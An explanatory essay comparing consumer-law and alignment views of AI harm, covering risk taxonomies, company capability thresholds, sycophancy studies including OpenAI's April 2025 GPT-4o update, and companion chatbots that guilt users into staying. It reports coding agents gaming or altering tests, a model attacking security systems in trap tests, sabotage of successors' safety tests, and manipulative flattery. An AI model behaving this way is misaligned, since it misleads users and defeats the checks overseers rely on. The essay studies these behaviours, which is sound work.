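Suppose a coding agent trains only on projects whose tests are all correct. The same code then passes the tests and meets the specification, so the agent earns the same reward for pursuing either goal and could learn either one. On a new project with a mistaken test, an agent that learned to pass tests would write code that violates the specification. The developer set the reward correctly for every training task, and could have prevented this failure only by including tasks on which the two goals require different code.

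In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal. If a swindler asks a model for a convincing fake letter from a bank and the model writes it, the model has done what its user intended. Making models follow users' intentions more faithfully does nothing to prevent such misuse and may make it easier. Developers try to prevent it by training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting access and watching for abuse.

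The same injury can come from any of these causes. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, its developer may have rewarded it for completing payments, whether or not the customer owed the money. The agent may have learned to trust every invoice because all the invoices in its training were genuine. Or a thief may have told it to take the money. Each case would be an economic loss on EPIC's lists, but an engineer would need to fix each one differently.

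### How researchers group risks now

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues classed harm from a robot that games its reward as an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" more narrowly, for harm that people or AI systems cause without realizing it, and puts systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent under misalignment. Under this newer scheme, the robot's harm might belong in either category, depending on whether the robot "knows" it is defying that intent, which is hard to establish.

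The broadest current grouping of AI harms comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Over 100 experts helped write the report, which is part of a series commissioned by governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains the report's three categories. Malicious use is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when a system fails or operates outside its intended limits. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use.

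Many consumer complaints fit this scheme. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists scams and fake intimate images under malicious use. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* gives misleading information as an example of a malfunction, so a chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine would belong in that category. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* also lists loss of control under malfunctions. A wrong dose and a system that no one can shut down cause very different harms, but both are failures of the system itself.

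A company's deliberate commercial choices fit the report's categories less well. Suppose a company designed the companion chatbot to plead with users not to leave. The company wants revenue and doesn't mean to hurt anyone, so "malicious use" seems wrong, and the chatbot has not malfunctioned. The systemic category includes risks to human autonomy, so it might apply if the practice became widespread. But the report has no category for the company's decision, which is what consumer law would examine.

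### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks group risks by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an area only if the ability can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be something people could not cause in the same way or at the same scale without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

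Each area has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At "Critical", it opens a new kind of route, and the safeguards must be in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many important, well-protected systems without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

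On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had crossed this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had done so before. The designation did not depend on anyone having been harmed. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

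The framework called for OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then judged its own safeguards sufficient. Two weeks before the designation, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording to Astra, but a company can change such rules while one of its models is approaching the limit.

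Astra also shows why a model's abilities and its tendency to misbehave need separate measurements. OpenAI set traps to see whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without the safeguards used in the released product, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In one announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and designated it the most dangerous in cybersecurity. The two judgments are compatible because risk depends on both likelihood and severity. But OpenAI based the traps on a known incident, so the test results are weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of yet.

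Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for misalignment itself. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Under this definition, raising the odds of a catastrophe counts as harm even if the catastrophe never happens. A system could raise those odds by corrupting the safety tests of its successor.

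Company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules, and it sets a much lower threshold for harm than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework.

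### What the categories sort by

| Scheme | Sorts by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Where the design process went wrong | Wrong objective; objective too costly to check; faulty learning |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Cause | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability, above a high bar of severity | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
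| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Type of threat, above a lower bar | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic | Capability or use, with catastrophic potential | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |

These schemes, unlike Citron and Solove's, do not sort harms by what the injured person lost. They are better suited to finding a cause or deciding when to add safeguards, and the company frameworks also set priorities, which the consumer lists do not. But they leave out a great deal. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that threshold is 100,000 times the $2 million overcharge that the FTC could treat as a substantial injury. Even the lower threshold applies mainly to single incidents, so sixty separate deaths after people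 took a chatbot's medical advice might not meet it. Both companies acknowledge that other harms matter and deal with them under other policies.

In the alignment view, victims need not have used the product or count as consumers. A person infected with an engineered virus may never have heard of the model that helped to make it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects was really about avoiding "negative externalities", the economist's term for harm to outsiders, and that a system's actions should not harm other people's interests. But these schemes usually describe victims as a number or a population. A company can use a threshold to decide when to stop, but the threshold doesn't entitle an injured person to anything.

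### Whose intentions count

Critics can object that "what people intend" leaves open whose intentions count. The 2016 definition of an accident refers to what the designer had in mind, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes alignment research as matching an AI's goals to what its designers intended. If designers intend a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking, a chatbot that does so is aligned with their intentions, even if it is bad for its users. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real cases and looked for aspects that such technical frameworks do not adequately address.

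Even a single user's intentions can be unclear. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, although the tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under those instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and report any flawed tests. The bad instruction may account for most of the cheating in that experiment, but it explains less of the cheating on the realistic programs, where stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

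Alignment researchers can reply that the technical problem comes first, because a company that cannot make a system follow its own instructions cannot make it follow the law or respect the user's interests either. Many failures also involve no conflict of interest. For example, no developer, customer or member of the public wants a compiler that has memorized its tests.

This reply justifies the research, but it does not answer the objection in the case of the companion chatbot, where better technical control would only help the company do what it already intended. The definition of misalignment used here covers the case only because it refers to the people a system *should* serve, and deciding who they are requires a moral or legal judgment that no training method can supply. Consumer law supplies part of that judgment by forbidding a company to profit by misleading its customers.

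### Faults that have not injured anyone

A consumer advocate might also object that a fault in a model is not yet a harm to anybody. Some alignment research does define faults without reference to results. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies an agent's altering of the test files as reward hacking even if the finished program is correct, in which case the customer has received a working program.

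The objection is right that researchers claim too much when they call such an agent's behavior a harm, because under the engineering definitions the agent is a hazard. But it can still be sensible to act on a hazard. The agent that altered the tests of a correct program removed the evidence that would have revealed an error, and it may do the same to a later customer whose program has one.

Waiting for an injury is also a poor policy when the injury would be irreversible. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Aviation and nuclear power already address risks in advance through evidence-based arguments called safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs can continue, while admitting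 that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries. Consumer advocates have little reason to reject the principle of acting before harm occurs, since Kennedy asked for proof about drugs before their sale and the FTC can act on injuries that are only likely.

They do have reason to ask how likely an injury is, but a laboratory rate is seldom enough to estimate that. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks that the researchers had made impossible by including a contradiction. If one real programming job in a hundred contained such a contradiction and the agent behaved the same way, it would cheat on fewer than eight jobs in a thousand, and only some of that cheating would hurt anyone. To estimate the number of injuries, researchers would need to know how often such contradictions occur in ordinary work and what the resulting programs control.

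## Sycophancy: whether pleasing users injures them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users even when they are wrong. Researchers can seldom say how many people a cheating coding agent will hurt, but they can study sycophancy more directly by giving some people a flattering chatbot and others a plainer one, then measuring what each group thinks and does afterwards. Consumer organizations and alignment researchers both have reason to worry about sycophancy, but they would describe the same flattering answer differently.

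In consumer terms, a sycophantic answer is a defect that misleads the customer. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants an assessment, and a chatbot that praises every plan gives them something that only looks like one. If the company advertises accuracy, a regulator may have a case for deception. If the praise leads to an injury, the customer may have a claim for defective design. Both the regulator and the customer would want to know what the company knew. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions to put to companies, such as what research they have done on how sycophantic answers affect children, and whether they have assessed the effect on people's decisions and well-being.

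In alignment terms, sycophancy is a proxy failure, because training rewarded approval instead of usefulness. It is a fault even if no user acts on the flattery, and researchers also worry about what else a model learns along with it. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple conversations went on to use more strategic ways of raising their reward. Standard safety training did not reliably prevent this.

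### How approval becomes the goal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess a café plan that leaves out the rent. In answer A, the chatbot calls the plan exciting and suggests names for the café. In answer B, it points out the missing rent and shows that the café would lose money. For usefulness, A deserves 4 out of 10 and B deserves 8. But 60 of 100 raters prefer A, perhaps because they read quickly and A is more pleasant.

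Under the formula for preference training given earlier, a 60% chance of picking A means that the reward model scores A ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the adjustment that best balances score against penalty gives

odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If the chatbot originally gave answer A 30% of the time, the results are as follows.

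| Penalty weight β | Chance of answer A | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 39% | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4.2 |

When 60 of 100 raters prefer the worse answer and the penalty is light, the resulting chatbot gives that answer almost every time. This happens even though the other 40 raters voted against it and no one at the company asked for flattery.

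Mrinank Sharma and colleagues popularized this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested and pointed to human preference data as a likely source. They also distinguished three forms: changing an answer to fit the user's beliefs, slanting feedback to fit the user's preferences, and repeating the user's mistakes. Ye and colleagues later surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7% agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy.

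The preference data give it weaker support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human choices. Most often, the chosen and rejected answers were equally agreeable. Excluding ties, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The 59% figure is close to the café example, but much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

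When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the collections differed in whether people preferred the more agreeable answer. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study their values, the rejected answer was the more agreeable one 2.3 points more often. A company can therefore reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and what it asks them. But even a collection full of valid claims may train a model to agree with users, and the model may then agree with invalid claims too.

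Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. The first is the AI judges that developers increasingly use in place of human raters. Telling a judge to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony, rather than to play them down, raised a small model's inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, though the researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect. The second is the product's memory feature. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training.

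Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that seeking users' approval explains as much sycophancy as people think. They gave four recent models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. On this account, the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt contains.

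A developer who trains sycophancy away may produce a model that is merely stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with Sonnet's 98%, although half of those suggestions were correct. The experiment concerns factual questions, though, and a tendency to trust the prompt does not explain why a chatbot would call a bad poem brilliant. Preference training could also still explain why models give a user's unsupported word more weight than a neutral stranger's, as Shapira and colleagues found.

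### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for almost any idea and widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

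OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

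The company had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Test | What it examined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly "off"; sycophancy was not on their list |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | They included no measure of sycophancy |
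| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | Users seemed to like the model |

The user trial could not have exposed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had given too much weight to the same thing. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests would do well on such a test. Only the expert testers supplied independent evidence. OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were good, a decision it has since called wrong.

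By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the reversal and found wording that could have encouraged the flattery. OpenAI, however, attributed the flattery to training.

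OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April. The company admitted, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also observed that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try updates early, and block a release over behavioral faults even when user trials looked good.

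While the update was still in use, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, explained the problem to Fortune in terms of alignment, saying the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy for its models.

A consumer advocate would instead point out that OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it explained too little about what was different in its release notes. People who relied on ChatGPT for advice had no way of knowing that it had changed over the weekend, so they could hardly have avoided the danger. OpenAI also conceded that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it. OpenAI's account is unusually frank about its errors, but it includes no estimate of how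 many people acted on the flattery or how much harm they suffered as a result.

### What counts as sycophancy

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, but it is harder to say what the test should look for. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for at least eight kinds of behavior. They sorted these by what the model responds to and whether it does so openly. The numbers show how many papers covered each kind.

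| The model responds to | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone can check | Drops a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Leaves the user's error uncorrected (11) |
| An opinion | Endorses the user's view (30) | Selects evidence that favors it (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises the user (12) | Defers or lowers its standards (1) |
| The user's feelings | Endorses them, warranted or not (11) | Avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

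Researchers have concentrated on the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to score, but someone who asks for advice about a marriage is more likely to encounter other kinds.

Of the 106 experts in the survey, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed on what it is. Each rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. On average, they judged support for a user's opinions about equally sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or indirect (1.20), but they rated open flattery of the person at 1.15 and indirect forms, such as a deferential tone, at 0.14. Most of the experts were academics and two-thirds worked in the United States, so the survey is weaker evidence of what company staff believe.

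The disagreement changes which products look safe. The benchmark SycEval measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT measures validation in personal advice and ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic, so a company could truthfully advertise either result.

Even a narrow definition can be disputed. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then repeated the questions, adding only that the user leaned the other way. The models reversed their verdicts in 5% to 56% of cases, and more capable models did so less often. Jiang and colleagues count every reversal as sycophancy because the user had supplied no new argument.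 But a person's preferences sometimes bear on what is good for them. The models reversed most often on education (39%), workplace matters (32%) and relationships (32%), and least often on the environment (7%), where one person's taste matters less.

Other researchers would define sycophancy by different criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim needed correcting. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a three-part test to decide whether an answer is sycophantic, then grades how severe the consequences could be. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a 2025 review, makes a more basic criticism. It found no measure based on asking people whether they perceive the behavior as sycophantic, and it recommends "agreeableness bias" as a more accurate name for what the automated tests detect.

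When researchers asked people about sycophancy, the answers were mixed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to see excitement as good and obsequiousness as bad, and the ratings overlapped with those for empathy.

SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots, defines "excessively sycophantic" behavior as behavior likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This is a consumer definition, much like the European test of whether a practice distorts a person's decisions. Legislators using it don't have to list every form of flattery, but a regulator enforcing it would need to know which behaviors impair people's judgment.

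### What flattery does to people

The most prominent evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the poster, and the models still approved in 51% of them. In one case that The Decoder recounts, someone had hung their trash on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the intention "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

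Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma of this kind and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or matched the human verdict. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. They then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise mend things.

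| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but they did not disappear. Neither a warmer tone nor the label "AI" changed them significantly. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to these attitudes, which the researchers measured after a single exchange, and not to an inability to manage without the chatbot. The researchers also measured participants' willingness to apologize but did not check whether they went on to do so.

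Tone matters more during training. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm and empathetic can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. According to Ye and colleagues, the increase in sycophancy was substantial, and larger when users expressed vulnerability. This is compatible with the *Science* study's finding about tone. Rewording a fixed answer more warmly has little effect on the reader, but training a model for warmth changes which answers it gives, most of all to people in distress.

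*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so that approval could do harm.

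At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. That difference of 0.20 standard deviations means that about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average member of the sycophantic group. The sycophantic group also came 0.37 points closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equal sources of advice. They did not spend less time with other people or become less humble about their opinions, and their mood was no worse.

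The *Science* experiments with imagined dilemmas compared flattery with a reply that took the other side, so the criticism may have caused some of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues made an important improvement by adding a neutral chatbot to try to separate the two effects. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who discussed it with a neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologize, so this does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that approval alone may have less effect than their figures imply.

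### When a flattering chatbot improves decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether advice from a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further toward what they already favor. They recruited about 1,500 Americans and used 30 tasks that other economists had collected, such as estimating taxes, dividing money with a stranger, investing savings and judging public policies. Each person did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with a chatbot for a few minutes or did not, and then decided.

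The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users on average in each of the 30 tasks. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with it narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would grow.

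This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they did not know. The gap closed more when conversations included more objective facts and opposing arguments. People may also learn to expect flattery and discount it, since those who used AI at least weekly moved more than those who used it less often.

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, which is a clear benefit. But no fact determines how much someone should give to a stranger, and a generous person and a selfish one don't both become wiser by giving more similar amounts. The size of the effect also depends partly on three yes-or-no tasks, where anyone who changes their answer has to switch to the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' degree of certainty, the estimate fell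 to 0.13.

### How the results fit together

The studies appear to conflict mainly because they compare sycophantic AI with different things.

| Study | Comparison | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Sycophantic AI with non-sycophantic AI | Participants' own conflicts | Willingness to repair 0.49 points lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophantic AI with neutral AI | Personal dilemmas | Social satisfaction 0.20 standard deviations lower |
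| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, somewhat sycophantic AI with no AI | 30 decision tasks | Gap 0.22 standard deviations smaller |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-sycophantic AI with ordinary AI | The same tasks | Gap 0.18 standard deviations larger |

A chatbot can be better than no advice and worse than a franker chatbot. If people make 50 good decisions out of 100 alone, 55 with a flattering chatbot and 60 with a frank one, the flattering chatbot adds five good decisions compared with no advice but yields five fewer than the frank one. The last row of the table supports this reading. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, nearly all of its effect on the gap disappeared. They did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, which would have shown whether existing products could help people more by flattering them less.

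The subjects also differ in how much information a chatbot can add. On taxes, it may well have better information than the user, so even slanted advice contains something useful. In a quarrel, the facts the user lacks are mostly known only to the other person, and the chatbot gets only the user's account, so it can do little except approve or disapprove. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery may do more damage in disputes between people and in politics.

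A similar explanation can reconcile the findings about what users want. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like a moderate amount of flattery but dislike more than that. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models. All were sycophantic, but the level had not risen significantly since 2024, so companies may already have settled near the amount users prefer.

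### Whether a behavior that users like is a harm

One can argue from these results that ordinary sycophancy harms nobody. People like it, they make more accurate decisions after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than on their own, and the market seems to discourage the extreme form. A regulator who forced companies to make chatbots blunter might drive people away from advice that helps them.

But users' liking is poor evidence, because it is the same proxy that misled OpenAI in April 2025. In the three-way trial, the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The person waiting for an apology never used the chatbot and got no pleasure from it. An average can also hide a minority whom the flattery hurts badly.

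Consumer law and alignment research usually compare a product with a better version of it, rather than with no product at all. A court will ask whether the maker of a car with weak brakes could reasonably have fitted stronger ones, even though the car may be far better than no car. Alignment researchers compare a model with what its developer intended. Both groups would therefore compare a sycophantic chatbot with an equally capable one that flatters less. The comparison with no AI helps people decide whether to use chatbots at all.

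A randomized trial could settle most of the dispute. It would assign people to no chatbot, an ordinary commercial chatbot, or the same chatbot retrained to be frank. The researchers would have to check that the frank version still changed its answers when users correctly disagreed. Participants with a chatbot would consult it about their own decisions for at least six months. The trial should measure outcomes that do not depend on how the user feels: money gained or lost, apologies made, and reports from partners and friends who do not know which chatbot the participant had. It would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations.

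Such a study would still be too small to detect rare cases of serious harm. If none of 1,000 users were seriously harmed, the researchers could be confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. Among 500 million users, that rate could mean up to 1.5 million cases. Evidence about delusions and suicide has to come from sources such as complaints, medical records and conversation logs.

If the frank chatbot led to better decisions and relationships than the flattering one, flattery would be an avoidable injury, even if the flattering chatbot left people better off than no advice. If the two did equally well, the case for calling flattery an injury would be much weaker. Consumer advocates could still object that customers who asked for an honest opinion did not get one, and deception law does not require proof that anyone was worse off.

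## Manipulation and emotional dependence: intent, technique or effect

Users like being flattered by a chatbot, but some companion chatbots also try to stop them from leaving, which makes people stay longer without making the conversation more enjoyable. Most people would call that manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or impairs a person's judgment. Regulators and researchers use three tests to decide whether a particular chatbot is manipulative.

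- By intent, influence is manipulative if someone meant to get around the person's judgment.
- By technique, it is manipulative if it works through means such as guilt, false urgency or lies, whoever chose them and whether or not they succeed.
- By effect, it is manipulative if it leads people to believe or do something they otherwise would not have, usually at some cost to them.

When a user says goodbye, a companion chatbot might reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested this message on people after finding such replies in commercial apps. The plea is manipulative by technique as soon as the chatbot sends it, because it uses guilt and claims a need that the software almost certainly does not have. Whether it is manipulative by effect depends on whether the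 user stays and what the user loses by staying. The intent test is harder to apply because it requires finding out who wanted the user to stay, and there may be no such person.

### Which test each side uses

Consumer law rarely requires proof of intent. The FTC does not have to prove it in a deception case, and both the FTC's unfairness test and the European test of whether a practice distorts consumers' decisions depend on the practice's effect. European law also applies a standard of conduct, professional diligence.

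The EU's AI Act combines all three tests. Article 5 bans subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques whose objective or effect is to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. A plea that delays a user by half a minute would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

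Consumer campaigns usually name specific techniques. BEUC, for example, complained about false "low stock" warnings, which an investigator can record with a screenshot. The policy brief from DSA Observatory, which is not a consumer organization, addresses the engagement-dependent business models behind such techniques. It argues that traders should have to prove that their designs do not exploit users. A regulator would then not need evidence of intent.

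Alignment researchers also tend to look for techniques, since a model's words are easiest to examine before release. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and autonomy. They distinguish "process harm", which manipulation always causes because it does not respect a person's ability to reason, from "outcome harm", which occurs only if the influence works and the result is bad for the person. Process harm corresponds to technique and outcome harm to effect, but the word "deliberately" makes intent part of the definition too.

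### What companion apps say to people who are leaving

De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes and judged 59% of PolyBuzz's manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

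The sixth app, Flourish, never sent a manipulative reply, so the tactics are evidently avoidable. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, but a single exception cannot show that the company's mission is the reason. The audit used simulated users, so it measured what the apps send and not how often real people receive it. In three sets of real conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye, though long conversations included one more often.

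The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how much they would want to stop using an app that sent them.

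| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
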